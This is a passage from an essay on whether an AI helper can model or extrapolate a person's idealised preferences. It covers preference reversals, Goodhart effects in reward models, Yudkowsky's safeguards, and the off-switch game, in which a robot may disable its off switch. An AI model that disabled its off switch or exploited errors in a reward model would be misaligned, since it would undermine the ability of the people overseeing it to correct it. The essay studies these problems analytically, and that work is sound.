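If a helper judges each life by the values the man would have while living it, banking scores 1 and art 0.8, so the helper should steer him towards business school. This disregards his present wish to remain someone who loves art. If the helper judges both lives by his present values, art scores 0.8 and banking 0.3. But if he becomes a banker anyway, a helper who kept using those scores would keep trying to turn him back into an artist, even though he is content. Averaging his values over time doesn't help much. If he had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, the average could favour evening classes in art appreciation that he now considers worthless.

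More reflection won't remove this conflict, because Voorhoeve stipulates that the preferences are already fully informed and free of errors. He also assumes that nobody coerced the man or damaged his mind. Even a perfectly accurate model of both the artist and the banker would not determine which of them the helper should serve.

Preferences can also change to disfavour whichever option a person chooses. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes someone who would prefer to be unmarried if married, and married if unmarried. An excellent model would predict that this person would regret either choice.

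In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, people can't know what the outcome is like until they have experienced it, and the experience may change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have one. According to Paul, she can't choose by imagining each future and picking the one she would like better, because she can't imagine being a parent well enough and might come to like different things. Paul suggests that she can instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

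A model could partly fill the gap in Nora's knowledge. From the experience of thousands of similar women, it might predict that she would be glad of her choice whether or not she had a child. But evidence that parents and non-parents are each content with their own lives doesn't settle which life she should aim for.

### When the question changes the answer

So far this seems to favour asking the actual Fred, who presumably knows what he wants now even if the idealised Fred's preferences are indefinite. But psychologists have found that actual preferences can also depend on the procedure used to elicit them.

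In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students several pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both were worth just under $4 on average. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

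Someone who prefers the safer bet should presumably want at least as much money for it as for the riskier one. But 127 of the students, or 73%, put a higher price on the riskier bet in *every* pair in which they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while people setting a price start from the prize money and don't adjust it enough for the odds. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment with gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino, and again found many reversals.

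*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) describes an experiment in which 55 business students looked at wine, chocolates, computer accessories and a book. They wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, and said whether they would pay that price for each item. Then they stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. The 20% of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest offered $16.

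If Fred had been one of these students, he might not have had a price he was willing to pay until somebody asked him. A model could correctly predict his answers after high digits and after low digits without identifying a price he held independently of them. Asking Fred doesn't avoid the problem, because the helper has to ask for either a choice or a price, with or without mentioning a number first, and the question may help produce the preference he reports. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes this process.

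Bets and keyboards are limited evidence, since people have rarely thought about such things in advance and have little reason to care. The students could also have thought for longer. But what people conclude on reflection may also depend on how the question is presented. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people what it would be rational to choose in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Participants disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers. They may have understood the puzzle better, or just heard more from one side.

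### What behaviour leaves open

If asking people about their preferences disturbs those preferences, a helper might prefer to observe their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer can't deduce someone's preferences from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what that person would do in every possible situation.

They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, *R*, scores every action in every situation between −1 and 1. The planner, *p*, turns those scores into a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. An observer knows only π and has to work out *p* and *R* from it.

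For example, suppose that Fred makes three choices:

| Fred's options | What he does | Scores for a rational Fred | Scores for a contrary Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Takes tea | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea −1, coffee 0 |
| Walk or bus | Walks | Walk 1, bus 0 | Walk −1, bus 0 |
| Film or concert | Sees the film | Film 1, concert 0 | Film −1, concert 0 |

The rational Fred always takes the option he scores higher. The contrary Fred has the opposite preferences but always takes the option he scores lower. Both drink tea, walk and see the film, because reversing the scores and the planner together leaves the behaviour unchanged. A third Fred scores everything 0 and does the same things purely out of habit. Watching Fred for another year would only add rows to the table, and each row would fit all three accounts.

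Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't establish that Fred likes tea, even though the contrary Fred sounds absurd. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, a program for the contrary Fred is hardly longer than one for the rational Fred, since it adds little more than two minus signs. The program for the Fred with no preferences is about as short as any that fits his behaviour, because it only has to list what he does.

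A realistic account of a person would probably be longer than these. It would have to describe someone who is mostly sensible but overconfident, bad at planning and swayed by irrelevant numbers, and specify which of his choices are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue at length that a realistic account would be longer, but they offer this as a conjecture because proving it would require a formal definition of "realistic account".

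Asking Fred what he likes doesn't solve the problem, since his answer is one more piece of behaviour. If the contrary Fred also gets it wrong whenever he talks about himself, he will say that he loves tea. Believing him could lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper who knows nothing about which reward function is right. Whatever the helper does, its losses compared with the best it could have done will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function.

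People manage to understand each other anyway, so they must be assuming more than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra assumptions "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and can't come from observation alone. In Fred's case, it helps to assume that he has some preferences about these options and usually acts on them. This rules out the contrary Fred and the Fred with no preferences, but not a Fred who likes tea and walking and would still have preferred the concert. To deal with that possibility, the helper needs an assumption about when Fred goes wrong, such as that he chooses badly in a hurry, or that his later regrets are a good sign of a mistake.

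Researchers often assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, so serious mistakes are rare. This assumption works for random slips but badly for mistakes that people keep repeating. Someone who leaves home too late for the train every morning would appear to want to miss it. Other researchers build particular biases, such as a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, into their model of how people choose, and then infer the person's preferences and the strength of the bias together. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest using the fact that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

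Their theorem is about evidence, so Fred's preferences could still be entirely definite. A complete readout of his brain might also rule out the contrary Fred, if it showed nothing that could reverse all his choices. But someone would still have to decide which brain processes count as wanting something and which count as mistakes. Any model that corrects Fred's mistakes therefore includes somebody's view of what a mistake is. This is harmless when the choice is about tea, but it may determine whether a model reports that the Christian Scientist who refuses a transfusion wants one.

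### Preferences that are definite in part

A defender of models can accept that some idealised preferences are indefinite. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald. One commenter on gwern's summary argues that a theory of well-being should tolerate similar vagueness. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. This suggests that the helper should consider all the reasonable ways of extrapolating Fred's preferences and rely on the model only where they agree.

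Some evidence suggests that people's preferences are partly definite. The students who offered such different amounts for the keyboard nearly all agreed that it was worth more than a cordless trackball. Their digits affected the prices they offered much more than how they ranked the two items. Carlsmith similarly thinks that his possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but that hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. Voorhoeve's own solution is to judge welfare by a list of goods that people with values as different as the artist's and the banker's can all recognise, such as health, leisure and success in one's main endeavours.

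An easy case for the rule is Williams's man, who is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin. He would put the glass down whether he learned the truth from the label or the smell, and whether he learned it earlier or later. He doesn't have to compare two whole lives, and he won't turn into someone who values petrol. The helper does have to assume that he wanted a drink and that his belief about the gin was a mistake, but it would be hard to find a reasonable procedure that gave a different result.

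Nora's choice about whether to have a child is much harder. Suppose some simulated versions of her spend the first year of reflection among friends with small children, and others among friends who sail. Sixty per cent end up wanting a child and the rest don't. Under the rule, the model yields no answer about whether she should have one. It can still show that all the versions would want to know about a heritable illness, and that they would hate to decide on the basis of a false belief that they were infertile. This is useful for a helper to know, but it doesn't answer Nora's question.

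The rule also depends on which procedures count as reasonable. Somebody could get a unanimous verdict in favour of a child by dismissing the sailing friends as a distorting influence, or the opposite verdict by dismissing the toddlers. Nothing similar would change the verdict on the petrol. So a helper who wants to rely on a model could vary the list of procedures and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depends partly on who drew up the list.

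lukeprog and crazy88 would let the model speak more often. They propose simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with each other. One commenter on their article thinks that there can't be too many voices, only more than the hardware can handle. But computing power was never the difficulty in Nora's case. A simple majority of her versions would vote for a child, while a rule requiring two-thirds would leave the matter undecided, and nothing about Nora settles which rule to use. A vote may be a fair way of acting for someone who can't be reached, but it doesn't discover a preference that was there all along.

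If Nora is forty, doing nothing for several years is close to deciding against a child, so a helper who has to act can't wait for her simulated selves to agree. The helper can ask her, but her answer may depend on how the helper words the question and on whose children she saw last weekend, so it may be no better than the model as evidence of a settled preference. But if she has no settled preference, her answer can't misreport one, and she can make up her mind by answering, which a model can't do for her.

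## Approximate and exact extrapolation

Some questions about what a person would want on reflection have definite answers, as with the man about to drink petrol. But a helper has to work out even those answers from a model, and every model leaves things out. How much this matters depends on where the model goes wrong and how the helper uses it.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose a helper concludes that Fred, after long reflection, would throw away his grandmother's letters. The helper may be wrong about Fred as he is now. For example, Fred never talks about his family, so the helper's model describes him as unsentimental, but he rereads the letters every Christmas.

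Another is that the helper understands Fred as he is now but idealises him incorrectly. Perhaps the model predicts that years of thought would make him care less about keepsakes, when they would make him care more. The world where the simulated Fred does his thinking may also be wrong. Designers who believe in astrology, for example, might adjust their simulation until horoscopes come true in it. After centuries there, a simulated Fred would reasonably conclude that astrology works, a conclusion the real Fred would never have drawn from the real world.

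The helper could also carry out a bad procedure perfectly. Perhaps the procedure removes grief because its designers consider grief a bias, and Fred without grief would throw the letters away. The helper would then predict correctly, but it shouldn't have been asking what Fred would want without his grief.

An exact extrapolation is the result a procedure would give if someone carried it out in full on the real Fred. It contains no mistakes about Fred or about how reflection would change him, but the procedure itself can still be bad. Talking to Fred helps with the first kind of mistake, and better psychology or more computing power helps with the second. None of these is enough to choose a procedure, because that choice is partly a value judgement.

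Errors in a model of a person sometimes disappear during idealisation and sometimes grow. If the model is wrong about when Fred thinks a battle took place, it hardly matters, since a well-informed Fred would know the date. But if it underestimates how fond he is of his brother, every simulated conversation between them will start badly. After fifty simulated years the two may not be speaking, even though the real brothers would have made up within months.

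### What a helper can test

Nobody can check an extrapolation against a person's idealised preferences, because nobody ever observes them. A helper can check a model against Fred's actual choices, but some of those are bad decisions, so predicting them perfectly doesn't show that the model is right about his idealised preferences.

Suppose the model predicts that Fred would want box B, but Fred keeps asking for box A. The model may be wrong about Fred, or Fred may be wrong about where the diamond is. Scoring the model by how often it agrees with Fred counts both cases as the model's errors. A helper can avoid this by using the same model to predict both what Fred will choose today and what he would choose if he knew more. If the model predicts today's choices badly, there is little reason to trust its predictions of the informed ones. Accurate predictions of today's choices are encouraging,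 but the model may still be wrong about how Fred would change.

Some tests come closer. The helper could predict what Fred will want after a week's thought, seal the prediction, and give him the week. Or researchers could use what people wrote at thirty to predict their opinions at fifty, then compare the predictions with what those people now think. But bad luck, tiredness and perhaps a divorce can also affect what people think by fifty, and none of these belongs in an idealising procedure. These tests also cover only changes that people really go through, so they provide much less evidence about what someone would want after a thousand years of study.

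### Imitating someone and extrapolating them

A model can also pass tests of ordinary behaviour without containing much that could develop. A bigram model, for example, is a table of how likely each word is to follow any given word. If somebody builds one from all of Fred's Twitter posts, and Fred mostly posts football scores and "good morning", the table may imitate him rather well. But there is no sensible way to have it reflect for a year. It records which words Fred tends to write after "love", but not what would make him stop loving something.

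A language model trained on everything Fred ever wrote would be much better. It might give a convincing account of his views on the death penalty, and perhaps of what he would think after fifty more years of reflection. But it was trained to match sentences Fred really wrote, and he hasn't written any after those fifty years. It might work through the arguments much as Fred would, or it might produce what people typically write when they are trying to sound old and wise. Both could read well, and with no older Fred to compare them with, it would be hard to know which the helper had got.

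Varying the data may help show how much of the result comes from Fred. If a procedure produced profound moral advice from a one-pixel photograph of him, the advice might be excellent, but very little of it could have come from Fred. The helper could also replace Fred's writings with his neighbour's and run the procedure again. If the conclusions barely change, perhaps the two men really would agree after enough thought. But the procedure might be supplying the conclusions by itself, in which case the helper can't claim to be acting on Fred's own judgement.

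Imitation can still be useful. Someone who knows only how a friend usually behaves can work out that the friend would accept lemonade. Imitation becomes unreliable when the question depends on how the friend would change.

### How exact an extrapolation has to be

Yudkowsky thought no amount of computing power could simulate a person perfectly, because random quantum events would make the copy and the original diverge. He made an exception for people who already run as software on hardware that nothing outside can disturb. He also thought perfect simulation was unnecessary, because an AI could estimate the result of the full process without running it. He wanted to define the question so that the AI would be estimating a simple matter of fact.

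In his example, an approximate extrapolation of humankind might give 99% confidence that, in a perfect one, between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. The 99% is the modeller's confidence and the other figures are shares of the population, so the modeller could be nearly certain about the overall share while having little idea what any particular person would say.

A model can predict how many people in a large group will agree more reliably than it can predict any one person's answer. Suppose each of 10,000 people independently has an 80% chance of agreeing. There is then about a 99% chance that between 79% and 81% of them will agree, because individual surprises mostly cancel out. But errors that affect everybody in the same way don't cancel out. If the model exaggerates how much reflection weakens religious belief, it will be wrong about millions of people in the same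 direction, and adding more people will make the modeller more confident of the wrong total.

The example is also less comforting for Fred. If the helper knows only that about 80% of people would agree, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that Fred wouldn't. Yudkowsky accepts that predictions for individuals may be much less reliable than predictions for everyone together. And nobody can check how often perfect extrapolations fall inside a modeller's range, whereas anyone can check a forecaster's 99% forecasts by waiting for the weather.

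How detailed an extrapolation needs to be depends on what the result is for. For the emergency first aid that Yudkowsky has in mind, very coarse modelling might be enough, because an AI could choose measures that would be acceptable across the range of possible results. The same goes for one person. A stranger can be confident that Fred would want to be pulled out of a fire, but even a close friend might struggle to predict whether he would rather live in Leeds or Lisbon.

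### When the model is a person

A more detailed model can give a more exact answer, but one detailed enough to think as Fred would for fifty years may itself be a person. If so, the helper has put somebody through fifty years of life to settle a question about letters, and switching him off afterwards looks a lot like killing him. A careful helper could make matters worse by running a thousand Freds through different lives to measure how unpredictable Fred's volition is, including lives in which his children die, to see how that would affect his opinions.

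Yudkowsky points out that people imagine each other all the time without creating new people in their heads, so useful predictions don't need simulations that create people. He considers requiring that simulations not be sentient, and accepts that this might limit how accurately anyone could predict an individual. He worries more that the requirement could introduce systematic biases or keep the extrapolation from getting started. It could also block particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. He had no solution in 2004, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

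A simulated person might seem to solve at least the problem of permission. A forecast that Fred would agree isn't consent, but a simulated Fred who hears the proposal, thinks about it and says yes has agreed to something. If he has all of Fred's memories and values, his agreement might seem to count as Fred's.

One reason is that Fred and the simulated Fred stand to gain and lose different things. If the simulated Fred agrees that surgeons may remove one of Fred's kidneys, only Fred loses a kidney. An identical twin with the same opinions as Fred couldn't give this permission either. The twin's resemblance to Fred would only make his answer a good prediction of Fred's.

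Even if the simulated man, unlike a twin, remembers being Fred and is as much a continuation of the earlier Fred as the man outside, he has at most an equal claim over Fred's kidney. Co-owners of a house usually can't sell it unless both agree, and it would be odd to give a copy more power over Fred's kidney than a co-owner has over a house. The simulation has also changed him, since its purpose was to find out what Fred would think after reflection that Fred hasn't done.

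Fred could appoint his copy to decide for him, as people appoint lawyers to sign contracts. The copy's agreement would then bind Fred because Fred had appointed the copy. Without some arrangement like that, a model can't consent for Fred, however detailed it is. If the model is a person, he can consent to things that are his to decide, and the helper probably needed his permission before starting the simulation.

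### Choosing the best-looking option

If a helper uses the model to rate a single job that Fred has been offered, the model is as likely to overrate the job as to underrate it. But if the helper searches many jobs for the one with the highest score, the model probably overrates that job, because overrating a job raises its score.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose the helper scores 1,000 jobs and picks the best-looking one. Let *V* be how good a job really is for Fred, according to an exact extrapolation, and let *X* be the model's error, so that the score is *M* = *V* + *X*. Suppose that *V* and *X* are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how widely the jobs vary. About one job in six is more than one standard deviation better than average.)

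1. The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.
3. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The chosen job is really worth about 2.3.
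4. An exact model would have no error, and the helper would have found a job worth about 3.2.

Fred gets a very good job. But it is only half as good as its score, and nearly one standard deviation worse than the best job on the list. The same calculation for shorter and longer lists gives these averages:

| Options searched | Score of the chosen option | Its real value | Value an exact model would find |
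|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Searching further still helps Fred, though it also increases the disappointment. A helper who knows how large the errors tend to be can halve every score in advance. This removes the disappointment but leaves the jobs in the same order, so Fred gets the same job. If the model is less accurate about some jobs than others, the helper should reduce the less accurate scores more. This can change the choice, generally favouring jobs the helper understands well over jobs with high but less reliable scores.

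This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which people usually state as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study what happens when value and error both follow bell curves but needn't be independent. If *a* is the variance of the value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance (which is positive if they tend to rise together), the average value of options scoring above a high threshold *m* is roughly

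(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*.

If value and error have no covariance and the variance of value is twice that of error, the options' real value is about two-thirds of *m*. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect "benign" because real value keeps rising with the threshold, even though the scores become less useful for telling the top options apart.

The proof of the formula assumes that value varies more than error, which guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive. If errors vary more than value and are largest for bad options, *a* + *c* can be negative, in which case picking higher-scoring options makes Fred worse off.

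### Rare large errors and missing values

Bell curves make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that the model scores 999 of the 1,000 jobs perfectly. Fred once joked that he would love to keep a lighthouse, and the model treats the joke as a real preference, so it scores that job 50 points too high. The model would do very well in a test on a random sample of jobs. But the helper will send Fred to the lighthouse, which on average is worth no more to him than a job chosen at random. The much less accurate model in the earlier calculation found him a job worth 2.3.

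A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows, which makes very large values much more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when value and error are independent, the effect of raising the selection threshold depends on these tails. If the errors have sufficiently heavy tails compared with the real values, the chosen options eventually become no better on average than random ones. If the errors have light enough tails and real value has no upper limit, raising the threshold can increase the average value of the chosen options without limit.

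Keeping the helper close to its ordinary behaviour is a natural way to stop it from seeking out strange options, but Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. AI developers take a similar precaution when they train a language model to score well on a model of human preferences, by penalising it for departing too far from how it behaved before. With heavy-tailed errors, a helper could behave normally almost every day and, very occasionally, do something with an enormous but mistaken score. Its average score would be huge and its average behaviour nearly unchanged, while Fred gained nothing. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the score would prevent this.

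To see whether real models make such errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two fairly small reward models, which score a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but the errors may be distributed differently from the scores, and Kwa and colleagues think value and error probably aren't independent in practice.

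If value and error are connected, selection can be harmful. For example, a model might judge investments partly by the returns they advertise. Ordinary funds promise modest returns and swindlers promise the most spectacular ones, so the top of the model's list is the worst place to put Fred's savings. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a mathematical case with this structure. With one choice of parameters, a randomly picked option is worth 1 on average, but the roughly one in 10,000 options that score above 100 are worth about 0.0001 each.

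*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the general danger as increasing with the weight of the error's tail, from useless selection to harmful selection. This is a helpful rule of thumb, but Majka and El-Mhamdi's example is an exception, in which lighter tails make the value of the chosen options fall faster because of how the error depends on the value. So to judge how dangerous a model is, a helper needs to know which options the errors favour as well as how often the model makes large errors.

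Leaving out a value altogether often produces errors that favour bad options. Suppose a helper is choosing a house for Fred by price, size and light, but ignores how far Fred would be from his daughter. If the helper picks a house at random from Fred's own town, the omission hardly matters. If the helper searches the whole country for the largest, sunniest and cheapest house, the result will probably be remote, because remoteness helps make large houses cheap.

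Yudkowsky raises this problem for AI designers who want to write down a few moral principles. He imagines human motivation as a sum of hundreds of components and asks what would happen to components 11 to 245 if the designers copied the first ten fairly well. An AI that gave the rest no weight might restrict people's liberty to protect them from harm.

### Is value fragile?

Five years after his essay on extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky went much further in *Value is Fragile* (2009), arguing that some values are so important that a future shaped without them would be worth almost nothing, even if it respected every other human value. One is our dislike of repetition. A mind that shared all our values except this one might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. Another is that we want some of our feelings to be about something real. Without this value, people might feel that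 they had made a discovery or helped a friend when they had done neither. His final example is conscious experience. A mind that cared about discoveries but not about whether anyone enjoyed them might fill the universe with discoveries and leave nobody to appreciate them, though he isn't sure this is possible.

Yudkowsky says that more than one possible mistake would be ruinous, but not that every mistake would be. The essay gives conclusions more than arguments, as he acknowledges when he refers readers to years of his earlier writing.

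Katja Grace, who also writes about the risks of AI, wasn't convinced. She pointed out that in these examples, somebody writes a list of values and forgets one completely. A person describing a face in words might well forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on many faces doesn't usually leave them out, and its mistakes are much less serious. She thought that values learned in a similar way might be slightly off without being worthless. Yudkowsky's argument also seemed to her to assume that an AI with the wrong values takes over suddenly and keeps them forever. If people can keep correcting the AI, the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than it gains influence.

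A simple calculation supports part of her reply. Suppose the model's score for every option is within *e* of the true value. The option with the highest score is at most *e* worse than its score, and the option that is really best is at most *e* better than its score, so the option the helper chooses is at most 2*e* worse for Fred than the best one. This holds however many options the helper searches. Small differences in values therefore aren't ruinous if they lead to small errors about *every* option.

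But the guarantee holds only if the largest error is limited, and the lighthouse model had a disastrous largest error despite a tiny average one. Grace's comparison with faces has the same weakness. A system that generates faces normally produces typical ones, which look fine. When researchers instead search for the image that makes a recognition system respond most strongly, they often get noise that no person would recognise as a face. A helper that does roughly what sensible people do for Fred is like the face generator, but one that looks for the life with the highest possible score is more like the researchers' search.

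One can also accept that small differences between values matter without thinking that small differences between people do. Fred and his neighbour might start with slightly different characters and end up with the same values after enough reflection. But if the helper got those final values slightly wrong and pursued its version relentlessly, the result could be terrible. Conversely, the two men might never agree on what is best, yet each would be perfectly content with what the other chose.

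Yudkowsky argues persuasively that we should worry about an extremely powerful system that leaves out an entire value and that nobody can correct. He gives much less reason to worry about a helper that chooses from a short list of ordinary jobs, since Fred can resign if the job doesn't suit him. For cases in between, the model's average accuracy is less informative than how large its worst errors are, how hard the helper searches, and how soon somebody would notice a mistake.

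### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay includes several precautions against acting on a bad extrapolation. One is that an AI should need more certainty for "do this" than for "stop", because steering people towards one particular future takes much more influence than keeping them out of one. The job search gives another reason. If the helper only crosses out the ten worst-looking jobs and lets Fred choose from the other 990, there is practically no chance, with the bell-curve errors above, that it has removed the best job. Fred therefore loses almost nothing, whereas he loses nearly a standard deviation when the same model picks his job for him.

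This depends on having plenty of other options. If Fred is about to accept the only treatment that could save his life, "stop" is as drastic as anything a helper could tell him. Delay can have the same effect, as it would for Nora at forty.

Where the extrapolation doesn't converge on one result, Yudkowsky would leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. If the result becomes too unpredictable or contradictory, he thought a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

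These rules work well when the model's output shows its uncertainty, but they do nothing about errors that the output doesn't show. For example, the lighthouse gets a clear and confident score, and the simulated Fred in the astrologers' world might reach the same conclusion every time. As a remaining precaution against such errors, Yudkowsky suggests that the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. The judge could answer only yes or no, and so could stop the AI but not direct it.

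The programmers might then be tempted to try one procedure after another until the judge approved. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, because anyone who looks through enough procedures can find one that happens to suit them. As in the job search, the more procedures the programmers try, the more likely it is that the approved one has faults the judge can't see.

A judge would certainly reject a plan to cover the solar system in tiny smiling faces, one of Yudkowsky's examples of how a badly designed AI could go wrong. Subtler cases are much harder to judge. Yudkowsky asks how an American from 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. He expects that something about any good future would horrify people today,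 so a judge who rejected everything horrifying would also reject moral progress. He didn't decide whether a Last Judge was necessary, and hoped that a better theory would settle what checks an AI needed.

Fred could judge his own extrapolation. If he is told that a wiser Fred would throw away his grandmother's letters, he may remember something that the model left out, and a single mention of Christmas could expose the mistake. But if he is simply appalled, neither he nor the helper can tell from his reaction alone whether the model is wrong about him or he hasn't yet done the thinking that would change his mind.

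## When a well-informed agent should still ask

If Fred can expose a serious mistake in the helper's model just by mentioning Christmas, it seems sensible to talk to him before acting. But questions take up his time, and a good enough model might make most of them pointless. To see how much asking a model could replace, we can treat Fred's answer purely as evidence and set aside whether the helper needs his permission.

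### What an answer is worth

Suppose the helper is thinking of throwing Fred a surprise party. Let *U* be the value of the party to Fred, compared with not having one, and let E[*U*] be its average value given everything the helper knows. Without asking, the helper does best to hold the party only if E[*U*] is above zero, which yields max(E[*U*], 0). If the helper asks first and Fred answers correctly, the party goes ahead only if it would be good for him, which yields E[max(*U*, 0)] minus any value lost by asking.

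Before that cost, asking never does worse:

1. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U*, so its average is at least E[*U*].
2. max(*U*, 0) is also never below 0, so its average isn't either.
3. E[max(*U*, 0)] is therefore at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0, and so at least as large as max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose Fred has a 0.8 probability of enjoying the party, which would be worth +10, and a 0.2 probability of being mortified, which would be worth −30. Holding the party without asking yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking yields 0.8 × 10 = 8, because Fred turns the party down if he would hate it. If the probability that he would enjoy it is 0.98, holding the party yields 9.2 and asking yields 9.8, only 0.6 more. If asking reduces the value by one point, perhaps because it spoils the surprise, the helper should ask at 0.8 but hold the party without asking at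 0.98.

People also give wrong answers. Fred might decline out of modesty or accept out of politeness. Suppose he answers wrongly with probability *e*, however he really feels, and the helper does whatever he says. When the helper's confidence is 0.8, asking yields 8(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, which is more than the 2 from acting without asking only if *e* is below about 43%. At 0.98, asking yields 9.8(1 − *e*) − 0.6*e*, which is more than the 9.2 from acting without asking only if *e* is below about 6%.

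| Probability that Fred would enjoy the party | Acting on the model | Asking, if he answers correctly | Asking wins if his error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (no party) | 6 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 43% |
| 0.98 | 9.2 | 9.8 | 6% |
| 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.99 | 0.3% |

An answer is most useful when the helper is completely undecided, as at 0.75. As the probability rises above that, the tolerable error rate falls steeply, because when a party is very likely to go well, most refusals are mistakes. If 1,000 people in Fred's position at 0.98 each have a 10% chance of answering wrongly, 98 of the 980 who would enjoy a party will decline, along with 18 of the 20 who would hate it. A helper who cancels all 116 parties spares 18 people a horrible evening but deprives 98 of a good one, which is a net loss even if a horrible evening counts three times as much as a good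 one.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same reasoning to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can immediately carry out an act worth *U* to the human, which amounts to disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the act and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

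Their main theorem assumes that the human lets the act go ahead exactly when *U* is at least 0. On average, the robot then never does worse by waiting. If it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting immediately or switching itself off. The robot gains the smaller of two amounts: the average benefit it would lose by always switching itself off, and the average harm it would do by always acting. For Fred's party these are 8 and 6 at 0.8, so asking gains 6. At 0.98 they are 9.8 and 0.6, so asking gains 0.6.

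This works only if the human's choice depends on *U*. A robot has no reason to wait and see whether lightning will strike it, because lightning is just as likely to strike whether the robot's plan is good or bad. The theorem also assumes that waiting has no downside, that the robot cares only about what is good for the human, and that it has no other way of finding out what that is.

If the robot is certain what *U* is, it has reason to wait only if the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

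They treat people who are more sensible than toddlers but still fallible as noisily rational. If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an act worth *U*, and π′(*U*) is how quickly this probability rises as the act gets better. *C* is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is the benefit of consulting somebody whose choices respond to what is good for them, and the second is what the robot would lose if they overruled it at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term. The second term remains as long as the human sometimes overrules a good plan.

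Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and proposing it to Alice first is worth 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But if the chance that she answers wrongly or Rob mishears her is more than about 1.2%, booking without asking is better on average.

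Neth also separates *deferring* to someone from *learning* from them. A helper who defers has to do what Fred says, but a helper who only wants to learn can listen to Fred and then do something else. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent foreseeably worse off, provided that the agent maximises average value and is sure to update its beliefs correctly. So a helper like this can't expect to do worse by hearing Fred's answer, apart from the trouble of asking. But in the example of the 1,000 people, a helper who was free to ignore refusals would hold all the parties anyway, and Fred would probably find that more annoying than not being asked.

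### When the helper's model is wrong

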